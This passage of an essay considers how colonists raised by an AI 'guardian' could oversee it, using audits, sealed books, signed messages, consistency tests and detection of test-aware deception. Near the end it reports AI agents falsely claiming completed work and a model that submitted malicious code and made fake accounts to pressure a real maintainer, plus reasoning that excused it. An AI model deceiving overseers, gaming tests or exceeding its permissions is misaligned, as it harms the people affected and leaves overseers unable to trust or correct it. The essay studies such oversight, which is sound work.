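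The rules should set a date for the guardian to hand control of the air supply to the grown colonists. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares today's space companies with the chartered companies that once governed colonies. It finds that once people depend on a dominant provider, reform tends to come only after a crisis. In a sealed habitat, a crisis in the air supply could kill the people who would have carried out the reform.

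### Accounts, courts and visitors

Trust law treats the right to information as the one on which other rights depend. Evans (2014), a judge of Bermuda's Court of Appeal, describes a test of this right in *In the matter of an Application for Information about a Trust*. The trust held about a billion US dollars, and one beneficiary stood to receive 35 percent of it. Under the trust document, nobody could see the accounts without the protector's consent. The protector, who was also the main beneficiary, refused to release anything, at first even the document containing this rule.

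The court ordered the trustees to disclose the accounts. It accepted that the creator of a trust can restrict information, but not that this can remove the court's power to supervise. Evans quotes an earlier judgment that trustees owe beneficiaries an "irreducible core of obligations", without which there is no trust. The colony's rules could have a similar core. Any grown colonist should be able to read the accounts of air, food, medicine and births without giving a reason, and the other colonists should not be able to remove that right by vote.

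The colony would have no outside court able to control its guardian. On Earth, a court that appoints a guardian to manage a child's property can typically demand regular accounts and remove the guardian for misconduct, because officials will enforce its orders. Even there the process can be slow. The beneficiary in Bermuda first asked for the accounts in 2009 and won the appeal four years later. If the colony appealed to a court on Earth, the messages alone would take 24 years, and the guardian could ignore the ruling. Grown colonists would have to act as the court themselves, using the halt switch and the archive keys to enforce their rulings.

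The closest precedent for supervising a whole society's guardian may be the United Nations Trusteeship system, set up after the Second World War. Under this system, member states administered certain territories until the territories could govern themselves or become independent. *Chapter XIII* of the UN Charter let the Trusteeship Council check on the administering states, mainly by examining their reports, accepting petitions and sending visitors. Each administering state had to report every year by answering a questionnaire the Council had written, which made it harder to leave out awkward subjects. Half of the Council's members administered no territories.

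The Council did use these powers. The United Nations' *Article 87*, a record of the Council's practice, lists the petitions from each territory and how many days visitors spent there. But the Charter required the Council to agree the timing of visits with the states under inspection and to consult them when examining petitions.

Grown colonists could use all three methods without the concessions. The designers could write the first questionnaire before launch, and the colonists could add questions later. A child could give a petition to any adult without the guardian present. Adults could visit the nursery or the air plant unannounced, which would be much easier than it was for inspectors who had to cross an ocean.

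### Adults who want what they were taught to want

Colonists with working keys, their own oxygen and full accounts might still never refuse the guardian anything. It chose their stories and lessons, and praised them when they behaved as it wished. If it taught them that good people trust the guardian, they might consent only because of that teaching.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" offers one way to describe what would be wrong with this. Feinberg argued that children have "rights-in-trust", which are adult freedoms, such as choosing a religion, that a child can't use yet but that others can violate in advance. In Feinberg's example, cutting off a baby's legs violates its future right to walk down the street. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) notes that Feinberg imagines a trustee who protects these rights partly from the children themselves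 and, presumably, partly from their parents. In the colony the guardian would be both parent and trustee, so nobody would protect the children's rights from it.

In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Millum doubts that we can use Feinberg's argument to work out what children are owed. If parents had to keep as many options open as possible, a mother who moved to a city where the school had no music lessons would violate her son's rights. A right to a reasonable range of options is more plausible, but we need another argument to determine which options count. That problem would be acute in a colony of 200 people, which can't offer most of the careers or places to live that exist on Earth. Designers would have to choose a short list, and it should include the skills needed to live without the guardian.

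Millum also argues that adults have no right that others never influence what they want, so parents can't violate such a right in advance by passing on their values. On this view, parents who didn't try to shape a child's morals would fail in their duty. But Millum accepts that some methods are wrong. Parents who brainwashed a child until she couldn't think for herself would wrong her by damaging her ability to make choices, whatever they had taught her to prefer.

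Under this distinction, adults who share the guardian's values aren't its puppets if they could have come to disagree with it. Mianna Lotz, another philosopher whom Millum quotes, says that parents have a duty to develop a child's skills in "information seeking, critical reflection, deliberative independence". Colonists with those skills should be able to argue against a proposal they support, and they would sometimes disagree with each other. If all 40 adults had approved everything the guardian ever proposed, there would be reason to suspect their upbringing.

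But nobody inside the colony could easily settle the question. Feinberg imagined an ideal state that would let the "largest and most random possible assortment of influences" work on children. In the colony, children would be exposed only to what the designers packed and the guardian chose to show them.

The designers could reduce the problem by relying less on powers that someone has to want to use. People taught not to be curious about a sealed archive will never command the guardian to open it, so part of the archive should open automatically when the oldest colonists turn 15. That part could contain books that contradict the guardian and each other. Children could also practise refusing the guardian by voting regularly on meals or the layout of the dormitory, with the guardian required to obey. A vote against it at 21 would then feel less like a betrayal.

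The same reasoning applies to the air supply. Adults who had never wanted to run it might decline to take over, so the rules could require them to run it for a year before they could choose to give it back. That would override their wishes for the year, but they would then have experience of both arrangements when they chose.

### When colonists misuse their powers

Every power that protects the colonists from the guardian could also help some colonists dominate the rest. The 21 adults needed to use a secret are only about a tenth of the colony. Of the other 179 people, 160 have no vote because they are not grown, and many of those are small children who would be in danger if the guardian stopped caring for them.

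A halt should therefore stop the guardian from starting anything new while simple controllers keep the air, heat and feeding routines going. If it does only that, and expires after a few days unless the adults renew it, a fairly low voting threshold is reasonable. Changing the guardian's goals is far more dangerous. The rules could require 30 of the 40 adults to approve a change, and then three-quarters of all adults to approve it again a year later, when eight more people would have grown up. But 11 adults could then block a change the colony badly needed.

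The type of power matters as much as the threshold. If colonists could command a change of goals, a faction that gathered enough shares could order the guardian to serve only its own members. If the guardian instead needed their consent to change its goals, colonists could only accept or reject what it proposed. That protects the children from a faction, but it leaves the colonists unable to correct a guardian that had bad goals from the start and never proposed changing them. They could still halt it and run the colony themselves, if they had learned how. For a colony with few adults and many children, requiring consent seems safer, and the rules could let colonists command changes once adults were the majority.

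The Bermuda case shows how an overseer can abuse a position meant to protect others. The protector who withheld the accounts had the larger share of the trust, and used the power of consent against a beneficiary with a smaller share. Evans held that protectors must use this power in the interests of all the beneficiaries, even if they are beneficiaries themselves. Grown colonists would be in the same position towards the children, so their rules should include the same duty.

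Choosing overseers by lot makes them harder to capture. Cockell suggests that settlers picked this way could attend meetings about oxygen and write public reports. Suppose ten of the 40 adults belong to a faction, and the colony draws a panel of five. The faction would have a majority about 9 percent of the time. If each member writes a separate report, the faction could hide something only by holding all five places, which would happen about once in 2,600 draws. The colonists should draw the names from a bowl themselves, because a guardian that supplied the random numbers could choose the panel.

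## Checking what the guardian says against the world

A panel chosen by a fair draw from a bowl could still write a false report in good faith if the guardian supplied every figure its members read. The guardian is the colonists' teacher, library and radio, so to check it they need independent channels, sources of information that don't pass through anything it can alter. Few channels are perfectly independent, and designers would have to look for the point where the guardian could still interfere with each.

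### What colonists could find out for themselves

Some of the guardian's claims are much easier to check than others.

| How colonists could check | Examples |
|---|---|
| With their senses | The date, by counting sunrises; how many people live in the colony |
| With instruments they build | Whether the dormitory has enough oxygen; whether the air outside is poisonous |
| Only by word from Earth | What has become of Earth; whether Earth has sent other colonies |
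| Not at all | Why a child died ten years ago, if only the guardian saw the body; what the guardian said to the first infants |

Claims can move between these groups. The colonists can count sunrises only if they have a window. If all their daylight came from lamps, the guardian could make every day an hour longer, and after 25 years the colonists would have counted only 24 years. Any powers due to pass to them on a fixed date would then arrive a year late. Similarly, if the nursery wing were locked, they couldn't check the headcount.

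Designers can also make some claims easier to check. For example, colonists can partly check the guardian's claim about what caused a death if an adult sees the body and keeps a tissue sample for later testing.

### Ten sources from one machine

Suppose a colonist doubts the claim that the air outside is poisonous and checks ten sources, including a textbook, the weather screen, a survey robot and a bulletin from Earth. All ten support the claim. If each source were right nine times out of ten and erred independently, their agreement would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. But if the guardian wrote or relayed them all, one error or lie would change all ten, so their agreement multiplies the odds only by nine. The formula for the effective number of votes gives the same result, since ten sources with a correlation of 1 count as 10/(1 + 9), or one vote.

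People are bad at allowing for reports that share a source. In the four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), adults were as confident in a conclusion when all the reports came from one original source as when they came from several, even just after saying that independent sources were more believable.

Teaching colonists the principle may therefore not be enough. A fixed procedure might work better, such as tracing every report to whoever or whatever made the measurement, then counting measurements instead of reports.

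### The sky

The Lykov family shows that isolated people can learn about the outside world by watching the sky. According to Smithsonian magazine's *This Russian Family Lived Alone in the Siberian Wilderness for 40 Years*, Karp Lykov fled religious persecution in 1936 with his wife and two children. Two more children were born in the forest and knew the outside world only from their parents' stories. When Soviet geologists found the family in 1978, they had heard only vaguely about the Second World War. But they had kept track of time without a calendar, and in the 1950s they had noticed "stars" that crossed the sky quickly. These were satellites, and Karp came close to the truth when he guessed that people were sending up fires that looked like stars. He never believed the geologists when they said that people had walked on the Moon.

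Karp had grown up among other people, so he had more to reason from than a colonist would. Still, colonists could learn several useful things from the sky, including where they were. *A Demonstration of Interstellar Navigation Using New Horizons* (2025) describes how astronomers photographed two nearby stars from Earth and from a NASA spacecraft that was 47 times as far from Earth as the Sun is. The stars appeared in slightly different places in the two sets of pictures, and the astronomers used the difference to locate the spacecraft to within half the distance from Earth to the Sun. The colony is about 16,000 times as far away as that spacecraft was, so its nearest stars would have shifted enough for colonists to measure the change with a sighting tube and a protractor.

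They could also see the Sun, which from 12 light years away would be a fairly bright star. If the guardian said that the Sun had exploded 20 years ago, anyone at a window could see that this was false. But the Sun would look the same whether or not anyone was still alive on Earth.

The guardian could fake the view of the sky by fitting screens instead of windows. Colonists could detect an ordinary screen by walking past it, because a star seen through a real window shifts across the frame and a star in a fixed picture does not. The guardian could move the picture to match one viewer's movement, but two people standing apart would need to see different pictures at once. It would be easier for the guardian to give the colonists a false star map to compare with the real sky.

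### Simple physics and biology

Colonists could measure oxygen with damp steel wool, a glass tube closed at one end and a bowl of water. They would push the wool to the closed end, stand the open end in the water and wait a few days. The iron takes up oxygen as it rusts, and water rises to fill the space. In a tube 20 centimetres long, the water would rise about 4.2 centimetres if the air was 21 percent oxygen, and 3 centimetres in a dormitory where it was 15 percent.

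The colonists read the ruler themselves, but the guardian may have taught them what the reading means. If it had told them that healthy air raises the water by 3 centimetres, the dormitory would pass. The test would also miss the design error, because air that is 21 percent oxygen raises the water by the usual 4.2 centimetres even when the pressure is too low. The colonists would need a barometer to find that error, and they would have to know that pressure matters.

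But false physics is hard to teach consistently. The share of oxygen in the air also affects how much weight the iron gains from a tube of air, and how long a flame lasts in a closed jar. A guardian that changed one figure would have to change the others, and pupils who did an experiment outside the course might notice a conflict.

The colonists could also run biological tests. Suppose some adults suspect that their evening vitamins contain a sedative. Twenty of them could draw lots to decide who swallows the vitamin and who gets a lookalike made of flour, with one person keeping the list secret. In the morning, a friend could drop a ruler between each volunteer's fingers and note how far it falls before they catch it. If those who took the vitamin were clearly slower, that would suggest a sedative, without relying on the guardian's laboratory. But a guardian that overheard the plan could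 leave out the sedative that week, so the volunteers would need somewhere private to talk.

Colonists could test the air outside by putting crickets in a jar of it. This would reveal a fast poison but not a slow one, and the colonists would have to get the jar through an airlock that the guardian controls.

### Books sealed before launch

Many of these tests depend on a few pieces of reference information that the guardian could have altered, such as the normal oxygen level, a star map or the weight of a healthy four-year-old. Designers could print this information in books and seal the books before launch.

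The guardian might print forged replacements for the colony's books. Colonists could compare copies hidden in different places, but a correct star map wouldn't prove that a book was genuine, because a forger would copy the harmless pages accurately.

The guardian could also control how the colonists read, since it would teach them their language. The geologists who met the Lykovs could understand Karp, but his daughters' talk sounded to them like "a slow, blurred cooing". That happened by accident, but a guardian could deliberately teach children a meaning for "healthy" that included being sedated, or a language that none of the books used. The books should therefore begin with pictures. A drawing of a tube with water up to the fourth of twenty marks, beside a child playing, would be hard to reinterpret.

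Words alone can still prepare people for things they have never seen. Agafia, the youngest Lykov, recognised a horse on the geologists' television from her mother's descriptions. Those descriptions were true, but a child given false ones might be just as confident.

### Signed messages from Earth

The colonists can learn what has happened on Earth only from Earth's messages, which arrive through the guardian's radio, so each message should carry a digital signature. Earth would keep the secret key, and the designers would engrave the matching public key on the ship. Colonists with their own simple computer could then confirm that nobody had altered a message.

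A signature doesn't stop the guardian from withholding a message or presenting an old one as new. If Earth numbered its messages and stated in each one when the next was due, colonists would notice a gap. They could also send Earth a random word and ask for a signed reply containing it. That reply would prove that Earth had received their question, but they would wait 24 years for it, and the guardian could choose not to send the word.

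The engraved key would have to outlast the 1,200-year voyage. In their statement of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI point out that the weaknesses they found had always existed in the underlying mathematics. A key could therefore be unsafe at launch without anyone knowing. On Earth, the two companies plan to move their systems to newer schemes by mid-2027. A colony, however, could learn of a replacement key only from a message signed with the old one, and a guardian that had broken the old key could forge that message. Designers should therefore require two signatures based on different mathematics, at least one of them built from hashes, and engrave both public keys.

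Even a genuine message from Earth may be mistaken, because Earth learns about the colony mainly from the guardian's reports. If Earth praised the guardian's care of the children, it might only be repeating what the guardian had said.

Owning the antenna is the guardian's greatest advantage, because it can claim that Earth has fallen silent. Colonists would need their own antenna to check. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated how far away today's best instruments could detect Earth's radio signals, assuming an array of 197 dishes listening for an hour.

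| Signal from Earth | Detectable from |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar, which bounces beams off asteroids and planets | 12,000 light years |
| NASA's transmissions to distant spacecraft | 65 light years |
| Mobile phone networks | 4 light years |

Even with that array, colonists 12 light years away could not overhear Earth's everyday traffic, and they could detect the stronger signals only if the beams pointed at them. *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network* (2025) puts the range of NASA's transmissions lower, at about 23 light years for half an hour of listening. It gives a width of about an eighth of a degree for one of the wider beams from NASA's largest dishes. Such a beam covers only one part in three million of the sky, so hearing nothing would be very weak evidence that Earth was dead.

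A beam that Earth aimed at the colony would be much easier to detect. Detection range grows with the square root of the area of the dishes, so detecting a beam as strong as planetary radar from 12 light years away requires only a millionth of the array's area. Even with a receiver 20 times noisier than the array's, colonists could detect it with a dish about a metre across. Reading a message would take a larger dish, but the small one would be enough to show that Earth was still transmitting. The guardian could try to fake the beam with a nearby transmitter, but a genuine one would come from the Sun's position among the stars and disappear whenever the Sun set.

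This arrangement depends on people on Earth aiming a powerful transmitter at the colony for centuries, which nobody could guarantee at launch.

### When people reject true news

Colonists could receive a genuine message and still not believe it. This happened among Japanese settlers in Brazil at the end of the Second World War. According to the National Diet Library's *Chapter 6 Split and antagonism in the Japanese community (1)*, Brazil's Japanese-language newspapers closed in 1941. The settlers dismissed the Portuguese-language press as Allied propaganda and trusted only shortwave broadcasts from Japan. In August 1945 a broadcast told them that Japan had accepted defeat. Many soon decided that the news was false and Japan had won.

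Discover Nikkei's *Winners and losers* estimates that 70 to 80 percent of the settlers believed Japan had won, while Carvalho, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, estimates that 90 percent refused to accept defeat. Some doubted the defeat because they found it strange that the emperor's edict had appeared in Portuguese and that Japan had sent no envoy to 200,000 of its people.

Official proof of the defeat made things worse. In October 1945 community leaders obtained a copy of the edict and a message from Japan's foreign minister through the Red Cross. The believers in victory called them traitors, and from March 1946 extremists murdered several people who had accepted the defeat. The leaders then tried personal letters, giving the American consulate a list of 52 people, some under arrest, with the addresses of relatives and friends in Japan who could write to them. Their postcards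 arrived in December, and the violence ended in January 1947. The postcards may have helped, but the police had also arrested many extremists by then, and a new Japanese-language newspaper opened that month.

Personal letters don't always convince people either. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese soldier who hid on a Philippine island until 1974, rejected leaflets and letters from his family as tricks. He surrendered only when his former commander came to relieve him of duty, although some historians doubt he was as ignorant of the war's end as he said.

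No colonist would have a relative or commander on Earth whose manner they could recognise. Pen friends might partly make up for this, though a child who wrote at ten would be 34 when the first answer came. It would also help if colonists agreed, before any bad news arrived, on what evidence would convince them. The settlers in Brazil raised their objections only after hearing something they didn't want to believe.

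East Germany in 1989 is a more encouraging case. State television censored its coverage of the many citizens leaving the country, but most East Germans could also receive West German television. *Sometimes Less Is More* (Gläßel and Paula 2020) compares 17,551 approval ratings from weekly surveys with what West German news reported each day and where people could receive it. It shows that people turned against the state's news when they could check it against another source. Gläßel and Paula suggest that most authoritarian governments now censor selectively because they fear this reaction. A careful guardian would probably do the same once the colonists had an independent channel, so the colonists would be looking for a few lies among many true records.

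### Checking records at random

Suppose 1 percent of the guardian's records are false. The chance that 300 randomly chosen records are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent, so colonists who checked 300 records against reality would find at least one false record about 95 percent of the time. If each of the 40 adults checked one record a week, this would take less than eight weeks.

The calculation holds only if the colonists choose the entries at random, in a way the guardian can't predict or influence, and compare each one with reality through an independent channel that would reveal a false entry. If they only looked up the same figure on another of the guardian's screens, they would find no false entries, however many they checked. If their instruments revealed only half of the false entries, 300 checks would find at least one 78 percent of the time, and they would need about 600 to get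 back to 95 percent.

Both conditions are hard to meet with old records, because nobody can measure last year's air. If a colonist went to a randomly chosen room to take a reading, the guardian would see them arrive and could record the truth for that room. A better method is to fill a bottle with air in every room each day and wait until the guardian has committed itself to that day's log by publishing the log's fingerprint. Only then would the colonists roll dice to choose which bottles to test.

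The number of checks depends on how often the guardian's records are false.

| Share of records that are false | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| One record in a million | 950,000 |

Random checks would probably miss a single lie by the guardian, even an important one, so colonists should investigate every death and serious injury instead of sampling them.

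A false record could come from a faulty sensor as easily as from a deceptive guardian. There is no reason for a worn sensor's errors to favour the guardian, so if nearly every false record made the guardian's care look better, deception would be the more likely explanation. But a guardian could also make honest mistakes in its own favour.

### Secrets kept with permission

A good guardian might withhold some truths. A four-year-old doesn't need to know exactly how a playmate died, and the designers might order the guardian to keep certain facts about the mission from everyone. Omissions meant to create a false belief are still deception even when the designers permit them, because permission doesn't change what the colonists end up believing.

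Allowing the guardian to withhold some of the truth makes unauthorised deception harder to notice. A single refusal would be alarming if the guardian had to answer every question, but if it already refuses 20 questions a year for good reasons, a twenty-first refusal for a bad reason looks like the others. Suppose a child's playmate died because the guardian gave her the wrong dose of medicine. "She was very ill" would be a suitable answer for a small child, but it would also conceal the guardian's mistake.

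The best-known fictional example is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As Hein and Baxter retell the story, the ship's real mission was to investigate an alien object. Only HAL and a team of hibernating specialists knew this, and HAL broke down because it had to keep deceiving the two pilots. It also had instructions to continue the mission alone if the crew were incapacitated and it lost contact with Earth.

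HAL's story illustrates two difficulties, though his breakdown isn't evidence about how real AI systems would react to such an order. The pilots would have seen what looked like a malfunction, but its cause was an instruction they didn't know about. They also couldn't have relied on Earth to expose the secret, because the people in charge of the mission were keeping it. In the colony, a genuine signed message could support the guardian's false story if Earth had ordered the guardian to tell it.

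Research on a much milder deception suggests how people discover such secrets. *Debunking the Santa myth* (2024) asked 48 children and 383 adults how they had stopped believing in Santa Claus. They had stopped at about age eight on average, and most said it was partly because of what other people told them. Fewer mentioned something they had observed or worked out. About a third of the children and half of the adults had felt some negative emotion, though it was usually brief. Adults who remembered only negative feelings tended to have found out later and more abruptly.

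If only the guardian knew a secret, nobody else in the colony could let it slip. If the guardian told children the truth at 12, the older ones could tell the younger ones, so it would have to separate them or train the older ones to deceive. A rule that the guardian may stay silent but never say anything false would avoid some of these problems. The guardian could still say "I will tell you when you are 12", and the child would then know that there is something to ask about.

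Designers could also limit the number of secrets the guardian keeps. Before launch, they could list each secret's general subject, the reason for it, and the age or date at which it must end, then seal a copy for the first colonists to reach adulthood. Withholding anything not on the list would be a violation. The guardian should never be allowed to hide its own mistakes and should report them to every adult immediately. The list would not work for a secret whose existence was itself sensitive, so the safest course would be to send no such secrets.

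### What makes a lie expensive

A guardian that controlled everything the colonists saw and touched could make every check succeed. René Descartes imagined a demon that supplied all of a person's experiences. No experiment could rule out such a demon, because it would also supply the result. Similarly, the colonists' evidence would always fit both an honest guardian and one that had staged everything.

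Some stories may still be harder to maintain than others. Passing a check is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a dishonest guardian might have failed it. If an honest guardian would always pass and a dishonest one would pass half the time, passing doubles the odds that the guardian is honest. Passing ten such checks would multiply the odds by 1,024, provided a dishonest guardian's results were independent of one another. If a dishonest guardian would also always pass, no number of checks would change the odds.

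Colonists should prefer checks that are hard to fake. To maintain the lie that the outside air was poisonous, the guardian would have to intercept every jar, explain every surviving cricket and keep everyone indoors. To claim that Earth had stopped transmitting, it would only have to switch off a receiver. If the colonists then built a dish, it would have to jam the dish without being detected. Experiments that children invent are especially useful, because the guardian can't prepare for them years in advance.

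The colonists' bodies hold some clues to their origin. Hein and Baxter describe James Blish's story "Surface Tension", in which a crashed crew creates microscopic people to live in puddles on another world. Their descendants know nothing about their origin, but after sixteen generations they sense that they don't fit their surroundings and build a two-inch wooden spaceship to leave the water. Human colonists would have a body clock that runs at close to 24 hours, whatever the length of the planet's day. A colonist who measured it in a room without clocks or daylight would have evidence that their ancestors came from elsewhere.

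The guardian could most easily get away with lying about the past. Adults can attend the next birth or examine the next body, but no colonist was an adult during the first 21 years. The earliest children can compare their memories of that time, but they have only the guardian's account of what happened when they were infants.

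## Testing the guardian itself

When only the guardian saw what happened, colonists can't check its account independently, but they can still test the guardian. They can measure how often it is wrong, see whether its answers are consistent, and find out whether it behaves differently when it thinks nobody is checking. With the right equipment, they could also look inside the machine for signs of lying.

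### Answers the colonists already know

A known-answer test gives a system a question or task whose right result the tester already knows, without revealing that it is a test. Some airports test baggage screeners this way by inserting pictures of weapons into the images of real bags.

People who learned nearly everything from the guardian can still test it with samples whose answers they know. A colonist who dissolves five grams of salt in a litre of water knows the concentration. If the colonist slips the bottle in among the routine water samples, the laboratory's report will show whether the guardian measures salt correctly. Colonists could also divide one blood sample between two tubes labelled with different names and see whether the results match. Designers could supply harder cases, such as X-rays of known fractures with the diagnoses sealed separately.

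These examples test skill, but a test of honesty needs a question whose true answer the guardian might prefer not to give. Suppose a child sees a robot drop a tray of seedlings and tells an adult in private. A week later, the adult can ask the guardian why the seedlings died. If the guardian blames a fungus, it may be lying, or it may never have looked at the robot's records.

As with random checks of records, a few passes prove little. A guardian that gives wrong answers 5 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of passing 20 tests in a row. The results also apply only to the kind of question tested, so a guardian can measure salt accurately and still lie about why a child died.

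### A claim and its opposite

Colonists can test the guardian by asking it the same question on different days or in different words, even if they don't know the answer. If the replies conflict, at least one is wrong. The conflict may only be a lapse, since even the best current AI models sometimes miss an easy question that they answer correctly on another try. The test also won't catch a guardian that tells the same lie every time.

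Gorbett and colleagues use a stricter version, in which exactly one of two paired statements must be true. Suppose one colonist asks the guardian whether the dormitory's oxygen was above 18 percent at noon yesterday, and another asks whether it was 18 percent or less. Neither colonist knows that it was 15 percent.

| "Above 18 percent?" | "18 percent or less?" | What the answers reveal |
|---|---|---|
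| Yes | Yes | One answer must be wrong |
| No | No | One answer must be wrong |
| No | Yes | No contradiction; both answers are right |
| Yes | No | No contradiction; both answers are wrong |

The colonists can't distinguish the last two rows. Gorbett and colleagues call the last one a flip.

The method can also catch errors that two guardians share. In an example from the paper, two models judge 100 pairs, and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true statement, so a tester can count six shared errors without knowing which statements are true. The other four involve flips, so the tester cannot detect them. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no further analysis of the same replies could do better without extra assumptions. Swapping which statement in a pair is true would turn a shared flip into a shared correct answer without changing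 any reply.

In tests on real models, corrected for the models' habit of saying yes, the method revealed 30 to 78 percent of the falsehoods that two models both accepted, depending on the subject. It works worst on a guardian trained to be consistent, because almost all of that guardian's remaining errors would be flips. The method would also miss most planned lies.

The pairs need careful wording. "The milk is safe for adults" and "The milk is unsafe for infants" can both be true, so a guardian that accepts both hasn't contradicted itself. The oxygen questions specify noon yesterday because the air could change between one question and the next.

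Gorbett and colleagues looked for the hidden errors by training a detector on the models' internal activity. The detector ranked statements that two models both accepted by how suspicious they were. Of the most suspicious tenth, 31 to 48 percent were false, compared with 5 to 18 percent of a random selection. On unfamiliar subjects, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.82 to about 0.65 (0.5 is no better than guessing). Colonists could use such a ranking to choose which of the guardian's claims to measure first, but not to decide which are true.

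### Questioning guardians separately

If the colony has several guardians, the colonists can question them separately, as detectives do with suspects. They would first cut the data link between the guardians, then have each one commit to its answers before hearing the others'.

Suppose two guardians say they saw a child fall, and the colonists question each separately about five small details, such as which hand the child put out. If each guardian invented its answers independently, and each detail had four equally plausible versions, they would agree on all five only about once in 1,024 times. Agreement would be good evidence for the story, unless the guardians had already discussed it. They would normally share their records within seconds, so separate questioning works best on details they had no reason to exchange. Guardians of similar design might also invent similar details, just as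 they share errors. If their answers conflict, a debate between them could help the colonists decide which reading to check.

### Malfunction or deception?

Random faults don't depend on whether the guardian is being watched or would benefit from the error, while deception usually depends on both. The colonists can vary these two conditions and compare the guardian's errors across the four combinations.

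For example, they could roll dice to choose which air inspections to announce and which to keep secret. Half of the rooms would be ones the guardian maintains, where bad air would count against it. The rest would be greenhouses the colonists run, where bad air would be the colonists' fault. The table shows what share of the guardian's air records might turn out to be false under four explanations. The percentages are invented.

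| Explanation | Announced, guardian's rooms | Announced, colonists' rooms | Secret, guardian's rooms | Secret, colonists' rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fault | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Carelessness when nobody checks | 2% | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Bias in its own favour | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Deception | 2% | 2% | 10% | 2% |

The colonists can distinguish deception from a random fault because deception adds errors only where the guardian both benefits and expects no check. With 100 records in each case, they would expect to find about ten false records in that case and two in each of the others. A random fault that affected 2 percent of records would produce ten or more false records in fewer than one in 10,000 samples of that size.

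Innocent causes can also produce this pattern. The guardian might clean the sensors in its own rooms before an announced inspection just to be tidy. A guardian that lied about its rooms even during announced inspections would fall in a different row of the table and look merely biased. The table also can't distinguish a worn sensor from a design error.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) vary the pressure on AI agents in a similar way. They built 477 everyday computer tasks in which something might tempt an agent to misreport its work, such as an order from a supposed authority or a broken tool. Each task has a matching version without the pressure. An AI judge compares the agent's report with the record of what the agent did and saw. An agent that fails but admits the failure is not counted as deceptive, and only evidence that arrived before the report can count against an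 agent.

One task was to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user it couldn't read the file. Another wrote its own "return label", sent that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion. Among the nine models tested, the judge found deception in none of the 472 runs it could decide for Claude Opus 5, and in 25 percent of 459 such runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

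The colony's log could provide the same kind of evidence. If it shows that the guardian received a 15 percent oxygen reading at 9:00 and told the children at 9:05 that the air was normal, the guardian either mishandled the reading or lied about it, since a worn sensor can't explain the discrepancy.

### The Volkswagen emissions case

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of machines that behaved differently when tested. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary American roads with portable instruments connected to their exhausts. Two were Volkswagens that had passed the official laboratory test, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed near or below the limit, which suggested that road driving alone did not cause the excess.

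The company's software recognised the official test and fully controlled emissions only during that test. The deception was the work of people, who had written the software to do this. For about a year after the results came out in 2014, the company blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

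The official test accurately measured the exhaust during the test. The researchers found the problem by measuring it with their own equipment in ordinary use. Getting the company to admit the problem then required the power to withhold something it wanted. Colonists would need both independent measurements and that kind of power, and their machine might recognise tests without anyone having programmed it to.

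### Models that notice they are being tested

AI models already do this. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with internet access, when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute reports that no harm resulted. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the discovery came when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, not from the test's own results. This is another case where a separate measurement revealed what a machine was doing.

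Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. In the institute's October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much that belief mattered. They replayed the attack in a simulation and added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's working notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With enough of this information, the model usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run they observed. When the notes also contained instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models they tested also often attacked after saying that attacking would do harm.

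A guardian could give perfect answers about how to treat children and still treat them badly during a difficult job, which is a serious problem for any test made of questions. Colonists should therefore test its behavior as well as its answers.

The report also describes conduct that is hard to classify as malfunction or deception. Mythos 5 gave many bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, and every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported that conclusion. They call this "motivated reasoning", and it resembles the bias row in the table above. A guardian that sincerely believed such excuses would not be lying, but its errors would favour it as reliably as lies would.

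The researchers then placed eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model stays within its instructions, in only 2 percent of runs. Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence whether the newer models behave better or are just better at recognising a test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge for a related reason. It attacked in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

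A guardian would be unusually good at spotting tests, since it knows every room and could overhear most planning. The colonists' best tests would therefore be ordinary events that they record for themselves, such as the salt solution among the water samples. They should also not treat many good results in obvious tests as evidence of how the guardian behaves at night in the nursery.

### Reading activity inside the machine

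A probe that reads the guardian's internal activity might detect a lie that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Researchers have trained probes to look for deception and collusion. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a 2025 result in which probes trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on new examples of strategic deception.

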